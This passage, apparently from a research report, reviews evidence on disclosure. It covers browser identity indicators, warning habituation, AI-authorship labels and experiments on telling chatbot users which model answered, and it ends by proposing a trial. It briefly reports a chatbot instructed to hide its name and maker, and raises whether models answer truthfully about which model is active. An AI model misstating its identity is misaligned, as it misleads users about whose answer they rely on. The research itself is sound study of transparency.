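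In *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the legal scholar Lauren Willis agrees that disclosure fails but blames the lack of real regulation behind it. A company can use a disclosure to protect itself, because the law treats customers as having accepted whatever the company told them. A company that makes thousands of sales can draft every clause with care, but a customer can't reasonably study each one. Willis calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and argues that the remedy is to ban unfair terms directly.

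Ben-Shahar and Schneider partly agree with Willis. They want lawmakers to repeal useless mandates, give up this "easy escape from hard problems", and look for measures that address each problem directly. But they don't accept that every failed disclosure needs a replacement. Evidence from the CARD Act supports Willis here, since its limits on fees helped customers far more than its repayment information did. An AI equivalent of the Act's rule on credit limits would protect even users who never read labels, by forbidding a service to replace the model they selected unless they had agreed in advance.

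### When few people read a disclosure

A disclosure can help people who never see it, for example when journalists, researchers or consumer groups read it and pass on what matters. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the nudge*, argues that cities should publish detailed inspection data so that outsiders can check how well a grading system works and explain it to the public. AI companies' system cards, including the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, depend on the same kind of reader.

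Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that good intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and don't need it. That is plausible for restaurants, where a critic can order a meal, but less so for model identity. A researcher can test whether a service's answers have become worse, but may be unable to tell whether the company changed the model, shortened its thinking time or rewrote its instructions, because only the company has the records. Like a help page, an intermediary also can't tell a user which model wrote a particular answer.

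Disclosure can also change the discloser's own conduct. Jin lists several cases in which organisations improved although customers hardly reacted. After the US health programme Medicare published ratings of dialysis centres, fewer patients died at the centres with bad ratings, yet patients did not move elsewhere. Large water utilities that had to report contaminants reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe ones by 40% to 57%, though few of their customers could have switched to another supplier. When a 1986 law made companies report toxic emissions, some large companies promised cuts of up to 90% before the first reports came out. These promises are weaker evidence than measured cuts, but they suggest that the companies feared looking bad.

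Richard Craswell, a law professor, warns against judging every disclosure by whether consumers choose better. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success*, he separates disclosures meant to help people choose among existing products from those meant to push sellers towards better ones, and argues that each kind needs its own test. A public count of how often a service replaces the selected model might push the service to improve even if no subscriber ever looked at it.

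Pressure on disclosers can also backfire. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study finding that report cards for heart surgery made hospitals and surgeons reluctant to treat the sickest patients and left those patients worse off. American colleges must publish crime statistics, so a college that encourages students to report crimes looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. Similarly, if model labels require a service to announce every change of model, the service could be tempted to save money by quietly degrading its current model instead.

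### What the better results have in common

The studies measure different things, so the results in the table can't be ranked by size. But the results do show where people encountered each disclosure and how much effort it required of them.

| Disclosure | Where people meet it | What acting on it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Behind a link, while buying | Reading legal terms and comparing them with a rival's | 1 or 2 shoppers in 1,000 open it |
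| Repayment figures | On a statement that online customers rarely open | Paying more each month | 0.4 points more customers pay about the 36-month amount |
| Calorie labels | On the menu or beside the food | Choosing something with a lower number | 1.8% fewer calories selected |
| Hygiene scores on Yelp | On the page where people choose a restaurant | Choosing another restaurant | Purchase intentions 12% lower for low scorers |
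| Water quality reports | In a report from the utility | Customers can do little | 30% to 44% fewer violations at large utilities |

Customers responded more when they saw the information without having to look for it, knew at once whether it was good or bad, and had an easy alternative. The water reports had none of these advantages, but they worked because the utilities cared about their reputation and could fix the problem.

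Users see a model label while deciding whether to rely on the answer, but model names, unlike letter grades, usually have no obvious ranking. Users can act on the label if the service lets them switch back. In these markets, well-timed information, a clear ranking and the ability to act on it mostly came together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that takes experiments that change one feature of a notice at a time.

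## Experiments on how notices and identity labels are designed

Web browsers displayed identity labels long before chat services did. Most have shown a padlock beside a site's address, and some have added the name of the company that runs the site. These indicators are the closest precedent for a model label, because they tell users who they are dealing with when the page might look the same whoever runs it. Browser makers can hide an indicator from some users but not others, which lets researchers measure its effect.

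### Missing signs on a bank's login page

In a phishing attack, a fraudster copies a bank's login page to collect passwords. In the 2000s, customers had two main ways to spot a copy. The browser marked a secure connection with a padlock and the letters "https", and some banks showed each customer a picture the customer had chosen. These banks told customers not to type their password if the picture was missing.

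Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested whether people followed this advice in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007). They asked 67 customers of one bank to look up details such as the date of the last statement, and made the login page more alarming each time. They first removed the padlock and "https", then replaced the customer's picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, and finally replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning.

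All 63 customers whose behaviour the researchers could verify typed their password when the padlock was missing, and 58 of 60 did so when the picture was missing. The warning page stopped more people, but 30 of 57 continued past it.

Many of these people were playing the role of a doctor with a test account, so they had little to lose. Among those using their own accounts, 23 of 25 still typed their password without the picture, but only 8 of 22 continued past the warning. The warning always came last, so earlier oddities may have made people more suspicious. The notice about an upgrade gave an innocent reason for the missing picture, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the missing picture. A notice that the model has switched could fail in the same way if it came with a reassuring explanation.

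### The company name in Chrome

Until 2019, Chrome showed a company's legal name and country beside the address if the company had passed extra identity checks. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid the name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers.

Hiding the name made almost no difference to what people did. Those who saw the name and those who didn't both submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 page loads, and they were about equally likely to accept Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card. The two groups spent the same amount of time on the pages and left them in the same ways. At one of the 20 most popular sites, people without the name loaded fewer pages, but that measure didn't adjust for how much each group browsed overall.

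The only clear effect was that users who saw the name were more likely to click open a panel of site information. They opened it on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% for the other users, but seldom did anything once it was open. They may have been curious or may have clicked on the name by accident.

The sites in the experiment were genuine, so the results show whether users miss an identity label when nothing else looks wrong, but not whether the name would have helped someone who was already suspicious. Users of AI models are probably more often in the first situation, since an answer from a substitute model usually looks much like any other.

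Thompson and colleagues also ran surveys in which the label was visibly wrong. They showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC, and some of the pages gave the company's country as Mexico, Russia or Brazil. The wrong country did not significantly change how comfortable people felt logging in, and at most 8% of any group remarked on it. One person noticed the Mexican code on PayPal's page but still thought it seemed legitimate.

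In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. The researchers tried seven designs for the address bar, six of which emphasised the true domain. Overall, 85% of people identified the site as Google, and no design significantly changed their willingness to log in. Most of those who felt comfortable logging in said this was because the page looked familiar or they trusted Google. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that people can also be overconfident about reading addresses.

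In *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, O'Brien (2019) announced that Chrome 77 would move the company name into the panel behind the padlock. Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, explains that the name did not protect users as intended, took up space and could be confusing, as when the finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc." The project also concedes that no single study proves such a label can't work. In *Intent to Ship*, Hofmann (2019) reported that Firefox's developers planned the same change, and that Safari and Edge had already stopped showing the name.

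The move replaced an always-visible label with something close to disclosure on request. During the two-week experiment, only 0.45% of users without the visible name opened the panel for any reason, compared with 4.65% of those who saw the name. A service that moves a model's name from the answer into a menu should expect a similar fall in the number of users who see it.

### A familiar sign that people misread

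The padlock seems to matter more to people when researchers ask about it. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without it.

This finding seems to conflict with the bank experiment, in which all 63 customers carried on without the padlock. The shop was unfamiliar, which gave people more reason to look for reassurance. The survey also asked them to judge the shop's security, so they were already looking for signs of it, and they didn't have to act on their answers. A survey that asks people whether they would want to know which model answered could exaggerate the effect of a label for the same reasons.

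The padlock means only that the connection is secure, and a phishing site can have one. Only 11% of respondents chose that meaning alone. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. A label can therefore influence people because they misread it, and in the worked example of the two models, a misread label was worse than none. Chrome has since replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol, a change Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023).

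### Warnings that stop the user

Full-page browser warnings worked better in everyday use than the bank experiment might suggest. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million warnings, as recorded by the browsers. Firefox users continued past 7% of warnings about malicious software and 9% of phishing warnings. The figures for Chrome were 23% and 18%. These warnings were nearly always right, so most users made the safe choice.

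Users were more likely to continue past certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify that a site is the one named in its address. Firefox users continued past 33% of them and Chrome users past 70%. These warnings are often false alarms caused by a badly configured site, so continuing can be sensible.

Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how they counted warnings. Firefox could remember that a user trusted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Chrome would record nine warnings ignored out of ten, and Firefox one out of two, for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that users might have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points. They suspect that the repeated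 warnings also made Chrome users less attentive.

Differences between Chrome's warnings fit that suspicion. The most common certificate error made up 56% of the warnings, and users continued past 82% of those. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users continued past 57%. Users also dismissed the common warning faster. This was not a randomised experiment, so the errors may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of site they appeared on.

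Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser security warnings. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Of the Firefox users who reached the last confirmation box for a certificate error, 85% confirmed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps. Adding "Are you sure?" to a notice that the model has changed would probably annoy users without making them think more about the change.

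The position of the explanation seems to matter more. Chrome gave the reason for a certificate error in the main warning, and users reacted differently to different reasons. Firefox put the reason behind a link and in the confirmation box, where users confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the error. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details" in about 11,000 warnings. If the reason for a change of model affects what a user should do, it should appear in the notice itself.

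### How repetition wears a warning down

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. To measure it over time, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, built an app store and told their student participants that it belonged to someone else. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three Android apps. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had learned to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data.

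The researchers analysed data from 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. In the group whose warnings always had the same design, the share of dangerous apps that students rejected fell from 87% to 55%. It fell less, from 87% to 76%, in the group whose warnings kept changing, with new colours, symbols and animations.

These students understood the warning and could easily pick another app. Yet by the end, the group whose warning design never changed was installing nearly half of the dangerous apps it encountered. They may have stopped looking at the warnings or learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored them. The second explanation applies equally to both groups, so it can't account for the 21-point gap between them. Users of a chat service could learn the same lesson if they ignore a few switch notices and the answers still seem fine.

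Brain scans and eye tracking also suggest that attention to warnings fades. In a separate five-day experiment by the same team, people's response to warnings weakened within each session and recovered only partly overnight. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues had already found this with brain scans and mouse tracking in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). But participants in the five-day experiment saw 260 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, so the app store results are a better guide to ordinary life.

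This problem is worse for a standing model label, because only the name inside it changes. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, reviewed by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same message box many times before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

Other messages can also reduce the attention users give a notice. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, examine whether people who are used to everyday notifications also ignore rare security warnings that look similar. If they do, users might overlook even their first notice of a model switch because it resembles an advertisement for a new feature.

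### What the words compare

Experiments outside the browser have varied the content of a disclosure. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse worked with a chain of payday lenders, which lend small sums until the borrower's next payday. Many borrowers renew the loan, paying the fee again each time. The economists varied what was on the envelopes in which cashiers handed over the money.

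One envelope compared the loan's annual interest rate with the rates on other kinds of credit. Another showed how the fees add up in dollars. A $300 loan cost $45 for two weeks but $270 over three months of renewals, compared with about $15 on a credit card. Over the next four months, the dollar figures reduced borrowing by about a tenth, while the interest rates had a weaker and less certain effect. Lenders already had to disclose the fee and the annual rate, so the dollar figures helped by showing a total that borrowers tend not to work out for themselves.

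Like the annual rate, a model's name is accurate but hard to translate into consequences. A notice closer to the dollar figures would read "This model makes about three times as many mistakes on questions like yours". Such a notice would need reliable error rates for different kinds of question, which few services publish.

In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues tested a standard table for privacy policies, modelled on food nutrition labels. In an online study, 764 people answered questions about companies' policies. Those who had a standardised format found the answers faster and more accurately than those who had ordinary text. But the researchers had asked participants to look at the policies, so the experiment measured understanding, not whether people would notice the table or act on it.

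*Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013) came closer to measuring what people do. Android showed its permissions screen only after a user had picked an app. Kelley and two colleagues put a short "Privacy Facts" box on the app's store page, where people were still comparing apps. In an online experiment with 366 people, the box led them to choose apps that requested fewer permissions. The box appeared earlier than Android's screen and was clearer, so either change could explain the improvement.

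Clearer wording alone can achieve very little. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar, who is a critic of disclosure laws, and Adam Chilton asked people intimate questions about their sex lives. They first showed them a privacy notice that described worrying uses of their answers. Some people saw a conventional notice, and others saw versions simplified according to expert advice, including a short warning label. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed.

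The results of the two sets of privacy experiments are compatible. Kelley's participants had a reason to read, either to answer a question or to choose between apps, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants had come to complete a survey and had no alternative survey with better terms. Simplifying a notice helps people who are already looking for something in it, but it doesn't give other people a reason to read it.

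### Why some designs changed behaviour

Whether users had to notice something themselves explains much of the difference between the failures and the successes. The bank's customers had to notice a missing picture, and PayPal's had to notice two wrong letters. A full-page warning replaces the page users were trying to open, so they can't continue without responding to it.

The malware warnings also included advice to leave the site and a button for doing so. Users who saw a company name had to work out whether it was the right company and what to do if it wasn't. Thompson and colleagues conclude that browsers should interrupt users when a site's identity looks suspicious, instead of relying on them to check a reassuring sign. But their own experiments tested only the signs, and they base the case for interruption on earlier research such as Akhawe and Felt's.

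Getting people to notice a warning didn't always change what they did. The students in the app store had to respond to each warning but still installed many dangerous apps. The payday loan envelopes reduced borrowing without interrupting anyone. They showed borrowers a large cost they hadn't added up, and borrowers could respond by borrowing less next time.

A switch of models differs from all these cases because the substitute model often gives an equally good answer, whereas malware is almost always bad for the user. A full-page warning about a switch would exaggerate the danger, and users would soon discover that.

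### The cost of interrupting often

An interruption takes time from everyone who sees it, including people who don't need it. The worked example from decision theory shows roughly how much time a notice could justify. A switch notice on each of the weaker model's 20 answers was worth up to 0.2 of a check per notice, or one minute if checking an answer takes five minutes. If users heed only 55% of notices, as the students shown unchanging warnings did by the end, the average value falls to at most 33 seconds.

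A notice that takes five seconds to read would still be worthwhile for these users. Even if nobody else got anything from it, it would be worthwhile overall as long as at least 15% of the people who saw it were in their position. These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that everyone who heeds the notice interprets it correctly. Still, the seconds spent reading seem to matter less than the attention that pointless notices use up.

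The best kind of notice therefore depends on how often a service switches models. Routing by difficulty can change the model many times in an afternoon, usually without harm. If each change interrupted the user, most notices would be false alarms, like many of Chrome's certificate warnings. A quiet label suits routine routing better, even though most people will overlook it. A fallback at a usage limit happens less often and lasts longer, so one interruption at the start disturbs the user little and can be relevant to many later answers. The same is true when a safety check moves the rest of a conversation to a weaker model, a kind of change that Anthropic's apps already announce.

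The table lists the best evidence for each design feature. The last column is inferred, because none of these experiments tested a model label or a switch notice.

| Feature | Best evidence | Prediction for a model label or switch notice (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Thompson and colleagues: without a visible company name, users opened the information panel on 0.02% of page loads | A name behind a menu reaches almost nobody. A name on the answer reaches more people, but few will act on it |
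| Timing | Kelley and colleagues: privacy facts shown while people compared apps led to choices with fewer permissions, though the facts were also clearer | A notice works best before the user relies on the answer |
| Interruption | Akhawe and Felt: users heeded 77% to 93% of malware and phishing warnings | A notice that pauses the conversation gets noticed. Fewer users will heed it than heed a malware warning, because less is at stake |
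| Repetition | Vance and colleagues: rejection of dangerous apps fell from 87% to 55% in three weeks, or to 76% when the design varied | A label on every answer fades from attention, and so does a notice at every routine switch |
| Comparison | Bertrand and Morse: fees added up in dollars beside the cost of a credit card cut borrowing by about a tenth | "Weaker at this kind of task" works better than a model's name alone |
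| Attached action | No experiment here isolates it. Successful warnings offered a way out, but the students ignored many warnings despite an easy alternative | A button to switch back helps users who have noticed and understood the change, and does little for the rest |

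## Experiments with AI labels and model names

Browser and loan experiments can't show how people interpret a model's name. Experiments with AI systems come closer, but researchers use "disclosure" to mean several things. Some researchers tell participants that an AI is involved, others describe how capable the AI is, and a few name the model. Only the studies that name the model test model identity directly. ChatGPT users already know that an AI is answering, so an AI label gives them no new information, though it may matter a great deal to someone who thought they were talking to a human.

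### Saying that an AI is involved

The largest effect comes from a study of telephone sales, *Machines versus Humans*, in which Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers found the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was equally competent.

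The setting probably favoured a large effect, because the customers hadn't asked for the call and could refuse the offer without effort. The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now than in 2019. It was also weaker when the disclosure came late, which benefits the seller but gives the customer less chance to use the information.

More recent experiments have mostly measured attitudes. In 2025 two professors at the University of Arizona, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In each one, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, according to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought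 AI accurate. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. If the same holds for model switches, a service will lose some trust by announcing a switch, but less than if users discover one it hid.

Readers who trust a source less are not necessarily less influenced by it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Readers rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and it rose by 9.74 points on average.

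Nearly all readers believed the label they saw, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label. The rise in support differed by only 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and readers who saw none (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even if the label reduced persuasion by the most that this range allows, it would have removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Older readers were an exception, since the message persuaded them about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. Few people hold firm views on the topics used, which should have made any effect of the label easier to detect. But the label described the AI as an expert, so it may have added credibility as well as taking some away.

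*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment with a similar result. Readers who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice or share it. But in another study in the survey, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author.

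Labels have more influence when people compare two texts side by side. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants read pairs of passages, one by an AI and one by a human, and chose the one that better matched a given literary style. They chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. If the unlabelled choices are the best guide to the passages' quality, the true labels made people's judgement slightly worse. The AI label in the original experiment named GPT-4. Replications that used only general terms, such as "AI-authored", produced a bias of similar size, so the model's name seems to have added little to the word "AI".

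An AI label can occasionally help. In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024), students scored higher when a tip was labeled as AI-written, whether or not it was. The researchers suggest that students read those tips more carefully, or that the label made the questions seem easier. If students did score higher because they read more carefully, the label worked as a warning even when it was false.

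### Describing what the AI can do

People also respond to claims about an AI's qualities, including false ones. In medicine, an inert pill can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers have looked for similar placebo effects with AI. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) described the same chatbot's motives differently to different people before they talked to it. Those who expected it to care about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. A description can therefore affect how people judge a chatbot, though a claim about motives is quite different from a claim about ability.

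Most placebo studies concern ability. Thomas Kosch and colleagues, also in 2023, told one group that an adaptive system would support them in a word puzzle and another group that the system wasn't adaptive. Neither group had an adaptive system. Those who believed they had support rated their performance higher before and after the task, but did no better. In an earlier study, players enjoyed a game more when they thought its AI was adapting to them. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were happier with a social media feed when it had a control setting, even if the setting did nothing. A model picker could likewise please users without informing them.

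von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested the effect with a computer mouse. They asked 28 students to click on targets of various sizes and distances, 675 times each, in three conditions. In one, the students used an ordinary mouse. In another, they believed that a predictive AI was correcting their movements, and in the third, that an AI was reading their heart rate and perspiration through a sensor. The mouse was the same throughout, and the sensor measured nothing.

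The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but their speed, accuracy and error rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, and neither did their ratings of workload and usability. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one. People using a mouse can also see immediately whether they have hit the target, whereas a wrong answer from a chatbot can look exactly like a right one, so expectations could persist more easily with a chatbot.

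Klesel and Messer asked 365 British adults to choose between two versions of a fictional chatbot model called GREGALE, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. In one group, the stars were the only difference between the versions, and 4.7% of people chose the three-star version. The other group also saw an energy label that rated the three-star version B and the five-star version F, and 39.3% chose the three-star version.

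Of the other labels described here, only the sales chatbot's announcement changed behaviour as much as the two ratings. Like the disclosures that worked best in other markets, the ratings appeared when people were making a choice, were easy to interpret and took little effort to act on.

Among users who saw energy ratings, those who chose the three-star version reported lower median satisfaction than those who chose the five-star version (5.33 versus 6.00) and rated the quality lower. The two sets of users wrote about the same number of prompts, at about the same length, although the study had little power to detect a difference in either. Klesel and Messer call the lower satisfaction a placebo effect. This is plausible, but users chose their own version, and those who gave up two stars to save energy may have differed from the rest in other ways.

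### Naming the model

The closest test of a model's name is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 162 Americans one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a page giving the model's supposed name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants. For another third, it described a stronger model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. For the rest, it described a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to work on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

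The page changed people's expectations. Before using the model, those who saw the name of a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while those who saw the name of a weaker one rated it 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the experiment assigned the weakest model in the family to two-thirds of the people who saw flattering descriptions and the strongest to two-thirds of those who saw unflattering ones.

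The description did not significantly affect the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people were actually using. However, people given a flattering description submitted acronyms about twice as close to the model's own wording as people given an unflattering one. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but the first group mostly had weak models and the second mostly had strong ones, so a simple comparison of the groups can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the model.

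Whether a model had met people's expectations and whether they felt more capable after using it predicted how their opinion of it changed. The quality of the work did not, so people apparently didn't judge the models by it. But GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. Such noisy grades could hide a real connection between quality and opinion.

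Every participant used a named model, so the experiment can't show whether a true model name is better than none. Participants also never had to decide whether an answer was right, which is where the label was useful in the worked example. Misplaced trust has little effect on the result when people write acronyms with a chatbot. But when they accept or reject a factual answer, trust largely determines whether they end up with the right one, as Morabito and colleagues point out.

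Showing readers the same answers under true names, false names and no names would isolate the effect of a model's name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) used this design, but with AI models as the readers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged texts that the three of them had written. When the texts carried false names, the share of Gemini's preferences that went to texts labelled "Claude" rose from 11% to 51%. Texts by Claude scored 60% under their true name and 18% when labelled "Gemini". People may not share these biases, but the design would work equally well with human readers.

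In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence political views, researchers told the chatbot not to reveal its name or maker, so that attitudes to brands wouldn't affect the results. In a survey in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), fewer respondents were willing to keep using a model after reading examples in which it was confused about which model it was. Willingness fell most for education, professional questions and writing. Respondents may have overstated how much the confusion would affect their use, for the same reasons as in the padlock survey.

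### Blind comparisons

Blind comparisons test which model people prefer when they can't see its name. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic. The data company Surge AI then asked 490 paid evaluators to hold 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as sensitive life advice. Both models answered each prompt, labeled "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie.

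This gap is too small to support Surge AI's claim of a clear preference for GPT-4o, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in eight if evaluators had no preference overall. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that a public voting site that hid the model names also produced divided results, although visitors chose to take part and decided whether to post their scores.

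The even split doesn't show that the complaints were about the name, because the people who complained weren't a random sample. Many may have used GPT-4o for months and grown used to its manner, and a single conversation can't reproduce that familiarity. Evaluators also described real differences, finding GPT-4o warmer and GPT-5 less prone to flattery. An even split can mean that half of users strongly prefer each model. For them, a name would be useful even though it doesn't show which model is better overall.

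Names and settings that suggest a ranking can mislead users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Insights GPT-5* reports that people voting between pairs of answers ranked GPT-5 higher at low reasoning effort than at medium, and lowest at high. Someone who chose "high" because it sounded best might have liked the answers less.

None of these comparisons included a group that saw the models' names, so they can't show how much the names would have changed the votes. They also presented the two answers side by side. In ordinary use, a person whose model changes sees only the new model's answer and has to compare it with their memory of the old model's answers.

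### Do people notice a switch without help?

Few researchers have tested whether users notice a change of model. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) studied this with facial recognition software that helps people identify historical photographs. For *What Lies Beneath?*, they ran an online experiment on whether people could detect a change of model, then a diary study of people using the software in their own work. Users had difficulty noticing the updates and formed differing theories about what had changed. Facial recognition software returns a list of possible matches, whereas a chatbot's prose offers many more clues, such as tone, length and formatting.

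Those clues are weaker when the model changes mid-conversation, because the new model reads the old one's replies and tends to continue in the same style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) measures this with software trained to recognise models by their writing. When Claude Haiku wrote a whole conversation in place of the larger Claude Sonnet, the software detected the substitution 87% of the time. When Haiku took over a conversation that Sonnet had started, detection fell to 54%. For a substitute that wasn't in the software's training data, it fell from 97% to 55%. The drop was much smaller when GPT-5.6 Luna took over from Sol, with the best classifier's success rate falling from 97% to 94%.

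Most users have had no such training and aren't looking for a change, so they probably do worse than the software. They could still notice that the answers have become worse. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows that switching models mid-conversation measurably changes performance, sometimes after a single reply. But part of the reason is that the new model may keep its answers consistent with the previous model's instead of returning to the evidence, so a user could see a coherent conversation that is wrong.

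If people seldom detect a switch, they have to rely on being told. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes attaching a "route receipt" to each answer, a short record of the model the user requested, the model that answered, any fallback or safety intervention, and the tools used. In a survey of documentation from April 2026, Schmalbach found that several platforms already recorded some of these facts, but none supplied a complete, portable record for each answer. The receipts are meant more for auditors and engineers than for ordinary users. Schmalbach expects that most casual users will never look at one and wants receipts to be easy to ignore.

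### A trial that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned chat users to see or not see a notice that their model has changed. Existing evidence suggests that model names change users' expectations, but it does not show whether they also improve users' judgement. A trial could test this by varying the notice and the model change independently.

Participants would use a chat service each weekday for three weeks to answer questions with known answers, such as questions about the contents of a contract or a table of figures. They would earn money for correct answers and could check any reply against the source in about a minute. The payments should make checking worthwhile for the weaker model's replies but not for the stronger one's. Otherwise, even a perfectly informed user would have no reason to act on the notice, as in the worked example. On some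 days, the weaker model would take over mid-conversation without warning.

| Group | What happens on switch days | What users see |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The stronger model continues | Nothing |
| Silent switch | The weaker model takes over | Nothing |
| Name | The weaker model takes over | A notice with the new model's name |
| Comparison | The weaker model takes over | The name, and how often each model errs on such questions |
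| Comparison and button | The weaker model takes over | The same notice, with a button to switch back |
| False notice | The stronger model continues | A notice with the weaker model's name |

Researchers should measure noticing, understanding and action separately. They would measure noticing by asking users whether the model had changed. Being asked would make users more alert to changes, so only a random quarter of each group should get the question after the first switch, and the rest should get it at the end. The group with no change should be asked too, because some people will report switches that never happened. Researchers would measure understanding by asking which model makes more mistakes and whether the change will last. Action means checking a reply, resending a prompt or switching back.

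The main result would be the money each person loses through uncaught errors, plus the value of the time they spend checking. A fall in this total would mean the notice had improved people's decisions. If satisfaction fell but the total stayed the same, the notice would only have shifted expectations. The false notice would show how much of any drop in satisfaction comes from the words alone. Comparing the first week with the third would show whether people start ignoring the notice, as the students in the app store did.

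Suppose that 10% of users take some action within five replies of a silent switch, and that a notice is worth having if it raises this to 15%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 970 people per group, after correcting for multiple comparisons (each true notice against the silent switch, and the false notice against no change). The whole trial would need nearly 6,000 people, about four times as many as Gallegos and colleagues recruited, and each would have to take part for three weeks.

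Effects in real services could be much smaller. Detecting an effect as small as that of the credit card repayment figures would take about 51,000 people per group. Only a company with a large service could run such a trial, but it would be easy to set up. An AI company could vary its notices, as Chrome's developers did with company names, among users it was already moving to another model, and record who switched back, reworded the question or left. It would be wrong to send customers false notices, so the group receiving those belongs in the smaller trial, where participants can consent to the research and learn about the deception afterwards.

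## Whether people ask, and whether the model answers truthfully

In the proposed trial, users would receive every notice without asking for it. On-request disclosure, such as OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, informs users only if they ask and the model answers truthfully. The best evidence on both conditions comes from related research on whether people who suspect they are talking to an AI ask about it, and whether they get a truthful answer.

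### How people try to find out

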